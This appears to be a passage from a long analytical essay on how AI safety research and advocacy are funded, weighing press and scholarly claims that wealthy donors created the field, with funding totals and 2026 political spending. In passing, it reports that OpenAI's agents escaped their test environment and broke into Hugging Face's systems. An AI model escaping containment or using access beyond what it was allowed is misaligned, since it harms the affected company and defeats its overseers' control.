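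Policy work was similarly constrained at first, because every grant needed Karnofsky's approval. He wrote in 2016 that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that stage. He also worried that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to it, and so bring on bad laws. These views were defensible, but they limited what could be funded. Coefficient now has a policy team in Washington. It has also supported the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in government, and that support later became controversial. Tallinn has been a natural ally for campaigners who want hard limits on AI, as his stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

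The funder usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications, which must favour people its staff already know. The social circles of its staff and of people in the field overlap a good deal. Berger, for example, mentions in his letter that his wife works for MATS. Staff say that lack of time is now the main limit on their impact, so an unfamiliar group may lose out because nobody has time to investigate it.

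Grantees can also lose support. Longterm Wiki reports that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety received a $1.87 million "exit grant", a final payment to ease the end of funding, but gives no reason. Moskovitz signed the centre's statement on extinction that same year. If the entry is right, the staff were preparing to stop funding an organisation whose best-known project their main donor had endorsed, which is a small piece of evidence that the staff make the decisions.

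It is hard to find out whether critics stay quiet to protect their income, because people who censor themselves leave no record. They do have an incentive to stay quiet, because a group that loses Coefficient's support has few other places to ask for millions of dollars. Its leaders will think about that before they criticize the funder or a company its donors have backed.

Coefficient accepts some of this. Berger warns his staff against the "strategic funder" trap of believing they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He says they spread their money across many approaches and have no single theory of how to make AI go well. The organisation also wants more donors, and took its new name to mark this change. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, about a fifth of the total, though that figure covers all its causes,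 from malaria to farm animals.

The field's other funders are growing as well. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that in 2026 Longview will direct $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million. If that is right, Coefficient's share will fall to about 56 per cent even as its own spending more than doubles. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, and much of the other expected funding will come from shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, cites Berger's projection that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. She concludes that outside scrutiny of these companies increasingly depends on how much investors think they are worth.

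After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. According to Stan, Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so it had money that did not come from OpenAI.

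## Reporters and scholars who trace the field to wealthy backers

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon investigated the Horizon fellowships for technology experts in government, which Open Philanthropy had paid to start. Within four days other outlets had turned his well-documented story about influence into a larger one about where concern about AI came from.

### What Politico documented

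Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that he says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked in three federal departments, on two congressional committees and at think tanks.

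Bordelon also traced larger grants to the think tanks that advise Congress. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend both grants. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received a further $42 million in 2021. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was not final.

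The people Bordelon approached objected to what he and the critics he quoted inferred from these facts, but hardly disputed the facts themselves. Bordelon and the critics inferred that the network was steering Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. They also inferred that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, in which the donors had an interest, by keeping smaller competitors out. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made both arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on subjects in which their funder had a stake.

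The inference about profit is the weaker of the two. Altman had called for licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies, since smaller ones build less dangerous systems. Critics replied that only the richest companies could bear that burden. They may well be right, but the likely winners disagreed about licensing, which makes it hard to conclude that someone designed the policy for their benefit.

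Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when Horizon's founders were still running the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants. Bordelon quotes no fellows, but some of their employers commented. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

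Bordelon found one document that partly conflicts with these denials. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. This looks more like a mild preference than a test of belief, but the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's own fellowship page.

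David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from. That is hard to believe of the early programme, because Open Philanthropy had advertised it under its own name. His case is stronger for the later period, since Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows after the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

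Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this in 2023. More than half of the total came through three institutions that host donor-advised funds, and their filings don't show whose money it was.

### How influence became origin

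Bordelon described a network that was pushing policymakers to put the fear of AI first, though he did not report that donors had invented that fear. Supporters and critics both told him that Washington badly lacked staff who understood technology, which helped explain the network's success and had little to do with ideology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* focused its profile of Horizon on that shortage, while also noting that Horizon's first funder was an early backer of OpenAI. These facts could be read as evidence that the network was filling a gap in government or that it was taking over policymaking.

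Some of the money also went to people who were already concerned about existential risk. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, found that Matheny argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. Open Philanthropy did not exist then, so its grants can't explain his concern, though they do explain why he had $15.5 million to spend on AI and biosecurity at RAND in 2023.

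The retellings left out most of this. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". She did not mention Horizon or any of the denials. Miguel (2023), in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, had already gone further in The New American, a conservative magazine, the day after Bordelon's article appeared. He wrote that rich companies were spending heavily to stoke fears about AI and win policies that would help their profits. Miguel made three changes that Bordelon's evidence does not support. He replaced a foundation with a group of companies, presented the staffing of offices as the source of a fear, and stated a suspicion about motives as fact.

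Other writers described the donors' role more cautiously. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a technology elite that "boosted" the doomsaying. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, among those who hold the worry. Hagey's word "seeded" implies a larger role for the donors, and Weiss-Blatt and Sacks later gave them an even larger one.

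### The Post and the Times

Three months before Bordelon's story, the Washington Post published Nitasha Tiku's story about Stanford, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. The Post's subtitle, reproduced in the online forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, described a "billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students to fight killer AI. Tiku focuses on Musk, Tallinn, Buterin, Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She writes that they worked to push doomsayers from the margins of the technology industry into the mainstream.

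Tiku reports that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to start Stanford's Existential Risk Initiative, and that a new fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and as much as $100,000 for their group's expenses. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half.

Her interviews also point to other causes. Paul Edwards began planning a class on human extinction in 2018 and soon found that some students were more interested in rogue AI than in surveillance or autonomous weapons. This seems to have been well before the fellowship existed. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's alignment group, at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but he changed his mind after joining the university's effective altruism club and watching AI improve. Even Edwards, who thought an AI takeover was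 "not happening" for decades, decided after ChatGPT that there should be room to think about safety. Donors funded many effective altruism clubs, so they may have indirectly helped change Mukobi's mind, but they could not have bought the advances in AI that made the warnings look prescient to him.

Tiku barely mentions the field's thinkers. She traces the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" without naming Yudkowsky or his institute, and she discusses Bostrom mostly because of a racist message he had written decades earlier. She reports what a student organiser can earn, but not who made the arguments that the student found convincing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's narrower claim in 2026, that donors created a talent pipeline, fits the evidence better because fellowships need funding.

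Tiku reports that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent, her largest figure. That is more than the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give as the total of its grants to the whole field by 2023, so the two figures must cover different things. Tiku may have included grants for effective altruism generally.

In December 2023 Cade Metz and three colleagues at The New York Times published a history of the AI race called "Ego, Fear and Money". They open with the argument between Musk and Larry Page, which they place at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and they explain the race largely by the fears and rivalries of a few powerful men. Yudkowsky appears as the person who introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. An accompanying list of twelve people behind the modern AI movement included Yudkowsky and Thiel, but no women. The article is about how companies came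 to build AI, so it treats worry about safety mostly as a motive for their founders. It is better evidence about the origins of OpenAI than about those of a research field.

### Gebru and Torres on ideology

Scholars who criticise the field have given donors a smaller role than newspapers did. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres published their study in the journal First Monday in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists are optimistic about transforming humanity through technology and spreading into space.

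Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind much of the effort to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to escape accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. They trace these roots through the writings of people in the movements involved and the connections between them. This can show that an idea has ugly origins, but it is much weaker evidence about why a particular engineer or donor holds the idea today.

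Gebru and Torres set out to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a separate summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) lists Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. But in Gebru and Torres's explanation, ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI, and the billionaires matter because they believe in those ideologies or pay people who do. Their explanation is close to accounts that put ideas first, although they dislike the ideas.

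Popular versions of this account don't always distinguish people who share a movement's beliefs from people who fund it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows Gebru and Torres, lists Tallinn, Thiel and Buterin among the figures of rationalism. That description fits Tallinn much better than Thiel, who funded the movement but now attacks it.

The acronym was in use before the paper appeared. In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected that the label grouped people with opposed politics, including left-wing transhumanists like Hughes. Their objection has some merit in a history of AI safety, because Yudkowsky wants to halt the technology that others under the same label are racing to build, and a single cause can't easily explain both positions.

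### Gleiberman on effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, asked why effective altruism seemed to have moved from malaria nets to AI. She spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part. She analysed 4,836 texts, including 1,197 from three forums, out of a database of more than 12,000. She looked for recurring themes, used web archives to recover deleted pages, and tracked how money moved between organisations.

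The usual explanation is that money from Silicon Valley billionaires such as Musk and Bankman-Fried redirected the movement. Gleiberman calls this history oversimplified and revisionist. She argues that the leaders cared about AI and existential risk from the start, and emphasized global poverty in public because that cause attracted recruits.

Her evidence about the leaders is strong. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. In 2011 one of the group's leaders, writing under a pseudonym, advised a sister organisation to talk about lives saved in public and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk". Moskovitz's grantmakers did not make AI a major priority until 2016.

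It is less clear that the leaders were following a strategy. The same pseudonymous writer estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of ordinary members were very interested in existential risk, so most of them cared mainly about poverty. People who think we can influence the distant future will also draw different conclusions from the vague instruction to "do the most good" than people who don't, and neither group has to be hiding anything. Gleiberman accepts that members are sincere. She did not interview them, because she expected them to be less candid than they were on the forums, so she could not ask the leaders why they had chosen their examples.

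Gleiberman writes that the movement "simply would not exist" without its founders, most engaged members and funders. But in her account, the donors paid for an agenda that others had already chosen. Her account deserves more weight than most on this point because she is a severe critic of the movement and had no reason to flatter its thinkers.

### Ahmed and colleagues on field-building

Shazeda Ahmed began tracking AI safety with colleagues at Princeton in the spring of 2022. The university's Center for Information Technology Policy lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as collaborators on her related projects. The resulting paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), examines how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to produce and pass on knowledge.

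In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) read the founding texts on existential risk, identified the research, fellowships and institutions that donors were funding, and described the results. They found four main activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI's progress, technical research, and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. Even newcomers with no connection to effective altruism pass through institutions that it shaped.

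Starting with what donors fund is a sensible way to study field-building, which is largely spending, but it doesn't reliably show how much the money mattered, because donors will be behind most of the work studied. A team using this method could easily miss a professor who worked on safe robots with an ordinary government grant.

Ahmed and her colleagues date the AI safety community to the early 2000s and say that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund helped "in part" to bring its ideas into the mainstream in 2022. The fund collapsed with his company that year, but they observe that the community was "still going strong". The community therefore did not depend on Bankman-Fried, though Open Philanthropy still funded much of its work.

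Most reader replies were brief. One LessWrong reader complained that the introduction described many activities without making the main finding clear. SusanC, a commenter on Ahmed's essay, agreed that effective altruists had taken an interest in AI risk long before it became mainstream, but she expected newcomers, such as computer security specialists, to outnumber them soon and change the field's character. If she is right, an account of who funded the field in 2022 will become a less reliable guide to what its members think.

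The press and scholarly accounts are not independent, because Tiku quoted both Ahmed and Gebru in the Stanford story a year before their papers came out. Ahmed told her that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around exchanging ideas, a different explanation from the billionaires mentioned in the subtitle.

### Why the stories centre on donors

Funding is easier to document than how people came to their beliefs. American foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, and Open Philanthropy published the amounts and reasons for many of its own. A reporter can confirm in an afternoon that RAND received $5.5 million, but it could take months to learn what convinced Matheny about existential risk, and he might not remember. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that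 machines might come to dominate people. The newspaper accounts leave out Wiener, who left no grants for reporters to trace.

Writers also favor famous donors, which helps explain why Thiel appears in these stories and Robert Zahra does not. They also repeat large round numbers more often than corrections. Even careful scholars such as Campos and Schiff write that Musk donated $1 billion to OpenAI alongside gifts from Thiel, Altman and others, and that the money dwarfed earlier philanthropy in the field. The $1 billion was a pledge, and Musk gave only a small part of it.

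It is still worth asking who pays. Tax records are among the few parts of this history that don't depend on anyone's memory or vanity. Legislators ought to know who pays the fellows who advise them, even if the advice is excellent. Bordelon's persistence brought out Alstott's email and the 2022 recruitment document, which the people involved had not been eager to discuss. Paid positions also affect which views get heard. Raji complained that her side was far less organised than the network Open Philanthropy financed, and she could be right even if every fellow was sincere.

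But a grant record shows who supported a person, and usually not when or why that person came to hold a belief. Reporters also tend to examine the funding of one side at a time. The Omidyar members who received Alstott's email also belonged to a billionaire's network, but Bordelon mentions this only to identify them. Lazzaro notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. The comparison is rough, since one fellow working in a senator's office may have more influence than several outside lobbyists.

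A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, describes the opposing campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta with help from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It quotes Ted Lieu, a congressman who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before but now doubted that Congress had to crack down. Lieu said this was because nobody had told him clearly enough what harm a law would prevent, though someone who looked only at the money would attribute his change of mind to the lobbyists.

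## The charge that donors manufactured the field

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher behind David Sacks's claim about public distrust of AI, uses the funding records to argue that rich effective altruists inflated the AI safety field from the top down. She writes a newsletter called AI Panic. By the autumn of 2026, Pentagon officials and a student newspaper were attacking the same movement.

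### Weiss-Blatt's argument

Weiss-Blatt made her case in *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt in December 2023. When ChatGPT appeared, newspapers wrote about copyright and cheating students. By June 2023, TIME had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of this change to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. She reports that Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds and Open Philanthropy over 90 per cent of the centre's.

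By her count, effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist grantmaker. The total leaves out research on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes her conclusion that this "inflated ecosystem" is not "a grassroots movement. It's a top down one."

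Most of these facts look sound, but Weiss-Blatt's figure of 90 per cent for Musk can't be right for the Future of Life Institute's whole history. In a later post on X, preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she puts the institute's money at $665 million. Musk's $10 million grant is 1.5 per cent of that. The 90 per cent may describe a single year's accounts.

The bigger difficulty is that a large sum doesn't establish how the field began. The records would look the same, with hundreds of millions of dollars going to like-minded groups, whether donors invented the worry or researchers worried first and then persuaded some rich people. Dates are more useful than totals here, and her count starts in 2014, fourteen years after Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

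The later dates in Weiss-Blatt's account also fit her argument poorly. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed in November 2022, and she says the fear of extinction took off in the months that followed. If donors' money had been driving public attention from month to month, the loss of a major funder should have slowed it. This doesn't rule out the influence of other donors, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and grants can take years to have an effect. But it suggests that something else mattered more in 2023. Her article mentions several possible causes, including the release of ChatGPT, a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, and newspapers' habit of trying to outdo one another's headlines.

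Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger case that donors amplified the field than that they manufactured it. The Center for AI Safety, whose statement became prominent in the debate, depended on one funder. She also points out that many people who signed the pause letter did not believe AI threatened human survival and wanted to draw attention to other risks. A well-funded nonprofit had used their signatures to support its own concern.

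Weiss-Blatt gave a different account in a later Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. Relying heavily on Gleiberman's research, she argues that effective altruism "has always been devoted to this agenda" and that its founders planned from the start to mislead donors and new members. She quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who wrote in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" global poverty for anyone who took the arguments seriously. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority four years later.

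The 2023 article describes billionaires as being behind the campaign, while the later one includes donors among the people the campaign deceived. Weiss-Blatt could reconcile the two by saying that the founders had the idea and the billionaires made it big. That would be a reasonable history, but it would mean that the donors expanded the field rather than created it.

### What the totals count

The totals have risen quickly. In her post on X, Weiss-Blatt explains that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it brings them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, which attributes $5.9 billion in spending and another $37.8 billion in public commitments to effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic.

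Most of the $43.7 billion disappears once the items that aren't past spending on AI safety come out.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything spent or pledged | – | $43.7 billion |
| Take out pledges | $37.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Take out political donations | $0.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Take out Coefficient Giving's grants to other causes | $3.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

The pledges, by far the largest item, presumably consist mainly of the Anthropic co-founders' promised shares, which Pollard valued at $112 billion after the company went public. A new edition of the report could therefore more than double its headline total without any further donations.

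The second step assumes that the $5.9 billion includes the $611 million the group lists in political giving, of which 99.8 per cent went to Democrats. Moskovitz gave $135 million of this. Other donors in the report include Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who both have many reasons besides AI to support Democrats. Subtracting the whole sum is slightly too much, since some donors do choose candidates for their views on AI.

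The third step corrects the report's most misleading item. Bull Moose Project counts all $3.9 billion of Coefficient Giving's grants, though much of the money went to global health and farm animals. The total for AI safety is about $850 million, which combines Campos and Schiff's figure of $330 million up to 2023 with Coefficient's own figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025.

That leaves $850 million from Coefficient and about $1.4 billion from everyone else. Coefficient's $850 million is 2 per cent of the figure in the report's title. Adding the $1.4 billion would bring the total to 5 per cent, but it is unlikely that all of that money went to AI safety.

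Transfers between funders would lower it further. The FTX Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, which passes donors' money on to other groups, so adding up what both organisations gave would count some of those dollars twice. The effect across the whole field is hard to estimate because the public records are incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* acknowledges that its compiler does not know the size of Coefficient's unpublished AI grants.

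Estimates can also end up reported as actual spending when people copy them. The *Bulletin*'s 2026 figure of $350 million for Longview is double the total for the first half of the year. The compiler explains this in a note, but a later list could easily repeat the number without the note.

Counting all of Coefficient's giving will become even more misleading. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommended programmes between 2026 and 2028. At least $2 billion of this is for fighting malaria, which the Bull Moose method, if used in 2028, would count as AI safety funding.

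The New York Post reported the group's figures in a story about "doomers" spending a fortune. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the story deceptive, even by the Post's standards. The Post described the $611 million as going to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, whereas the Bull Moose summary presents it as political giving. The story quoted Nathan Leamer, head of Build American AI, complaining about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". His group has ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

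Even so, $850 million is a lot of money for a field with a few thousand researchers, and it supports the claim that one couple's fortune paid for much of the field's growth. But about 60 per cent of it dates from 2024 and 2025. All the contributions MIRI received from 2010 to 2015, when Thiel was still giving, come to less than 1 per cent of that amount, so a grand total gives almost no information about the years in which the field began.

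### Buterin's gift and Bankman-Fried's fund

The $665 million that Weiss-Blatt added came from Vitalik Buterin, who gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of cryptocurrency in 2021. It makes up more than two-fifths of her $1.5 billion total. An organisation needs years to spend a sum like this, so the gift is a better measure of what the institute could do later than of what the field had already done. Any grants the institute makes from the gift are part of the same $665 million, so adding them to the total would count the money twice.

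Buterin's gift also came seven years after the institute's founding and six years after Musk's grant programme. It made one advocacy group very rich, but the field already had institutes, a professional grantmaker and rudimentary journals of record.

Bankman-Fried figures more prominently in the accusations than in the field's funding. A jury convicted him of seven charges in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. When Sacks attacked the movement's donors in 2025, Bankman-Fried had been out of philanthropy for three years. His name is still useful to critics because it suggests that the rest of the money is dirty too. That is unfair to donors who had nothing to do with his fraud, though effective altruists did encourage people to earn as much as possible to give it away, and he was for a time their most prominent example.

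### From the field to the public

Weiss-Blatt had mapped a network that Sacks called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said that its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

This striking gap would support Sacks only if the two countries differed mainly in how much donors had spent. They also differ in how freely newspapers can criticise a technology the government favours, and in how new technology has affected ordinary people's incomes over the last thirty years. A better test would compare countries with similar politics and media but different numbers of donor-funded groups.

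Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are not the ones billionaires discuss. People worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Weiss-Blatt deliberately left spending on most of those subjects out of her total, so the money she counted doesn't explain those worries well. Adelstein also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. He is right, but that doesn't settle how the belief spread.

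Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that technology had greatly improved human life, and that AI could do a great deal of good but carried unprecedented risks. The spokesperson said that leaders in both parties shared this view and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the subject. The reply answers the charge that the donors hate technology, but does not dispute the sums or explain where public distrust came from.

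The donors had mostly tried to persuade elite institutions, not the public, and The Philadelphia Inquirer describes paying for popular videos as a recent change of strategy. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI drew 1.8 million. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that another nonprofit close to the movement planned to pay for coverage of AI.

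Donors can clearly buy an audience, and Sacks would have had a better case if he had said they were starting to do so. A viewer who first hears about extinction in a sponsored video should know who sponsored it. But these campaigns are too recent to explain distrust that was already widespread, and far too recent to explain a research field that dates from the 2000s.

### The Pentagon and the Stanford Review

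The political attacks grew sharper after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts viewed 173 million times. Within days the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, collected similar remarks from other officials. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

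These officials were attacking what effective altruists believe, and they offered little evidence about who had funded those beliefs. They were also in a dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk, and it had sued the government. The movement is an easy target for a Republican administration, since 70 per cent of its members placed themselves on the left in a 2024 survey. None of this is evidence about whether donors created AI safety research, but it shows how useful that story had become to people who want to prevent regulation.

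Wang (2026) tried to supply the missing evidence in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Thiel co-founded in 1987. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang's account begins on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Two days later, congressmen Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte each introduced a bill on AI. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow the automation of AI research.

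Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traces both to effective altruism. Encode receives money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient. He was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Wang connects him to Bankman-Fried through the FTX Future Fund's gift to Longview, but the fund had collapsed more than a year before Hedley arrived.

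Guidelight's other leader is Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later criticised Anthropic. Wang links him to Anthropic because Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Wang also cites Adler's earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so would be an unlikely place to plan a slowdown.

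Wang shows that the organisers knew one another's circles and that some had effective altruist funding. This is worth publishing, since readers may assume that an open letter arose spontaneously. But "premeditated" implies a plan made before the events, and the links he found, which consist of jobs, accounts and donations, would look much the same if people already worried about AI had reacted quickly to alarming news. Similar reasoning would connect the Stanford Review itself to Yudkowsky through Thiel alone.

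Wang also notes that Lieu and Obernolte have both accepted donations from Anthropic. But Lieu may have acted when he did because the breach at Hugging Face removed his earlier doubts about strict laws. He cited the breach when he introduced his bill and said the danger was "no longer theoretical".

### The money on the other side

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, made the same accusation against the safety movement's critics. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts attacking the movement and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports.

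Johnston admits that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism. He also found heavy posting by people with no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who think talk of extinction is advertising for AI companies. His method shares some of the weakness of Wang's. He searched for accounts making these attacks and then looked for their connections, which can show that interested parties joined in but is less useful for showing who started the attacks.

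Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* offers more direct evidence of payment. It identifies over 80 influencers on X who probably took money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most disclosed no payment. A disclosure on one post named Build American AI, whose director had complained to the Post about the doomers' ecosystem.

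The opponents of regulation also had an early lead in election money. Their main political committee, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described a surge in pro-safety money that October.

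By the end of the midterm campaign, the safety side had outspent its opponents. Committees in favour of strict regulation had spent $44.4 million and committees opposed to it $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Defenders of AI safety can therefore no longer present themselves as the poorer side, at least in elections. Some of the $44.4 million came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors who care more about who controls AI than about extinction. Much of the rest came from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind one network.

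So AI companies and their investors were paying for both campaigns. This weakens the claim that the public was naturally optimistic until outside philanthropists spoiled its mood. It doesn't show that the philanthropists had no influence, and a reader who distrusts paid messages has good reason to distrust both campaigns.

### What polls can show

People who reject the charge often point to opinion polls. Forlini cites a Politico survey from September 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In an exit poll reported by Gage, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the same elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hundreds of groups funded by a donor could not produce these majorities by themselves.

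Polls don't show how people came to their views, however, so Sacks could accept all these numbers and say that the propaganda had worked. The exit poll is especially hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose over noise, water or electricity bills without any view about superintelligence.

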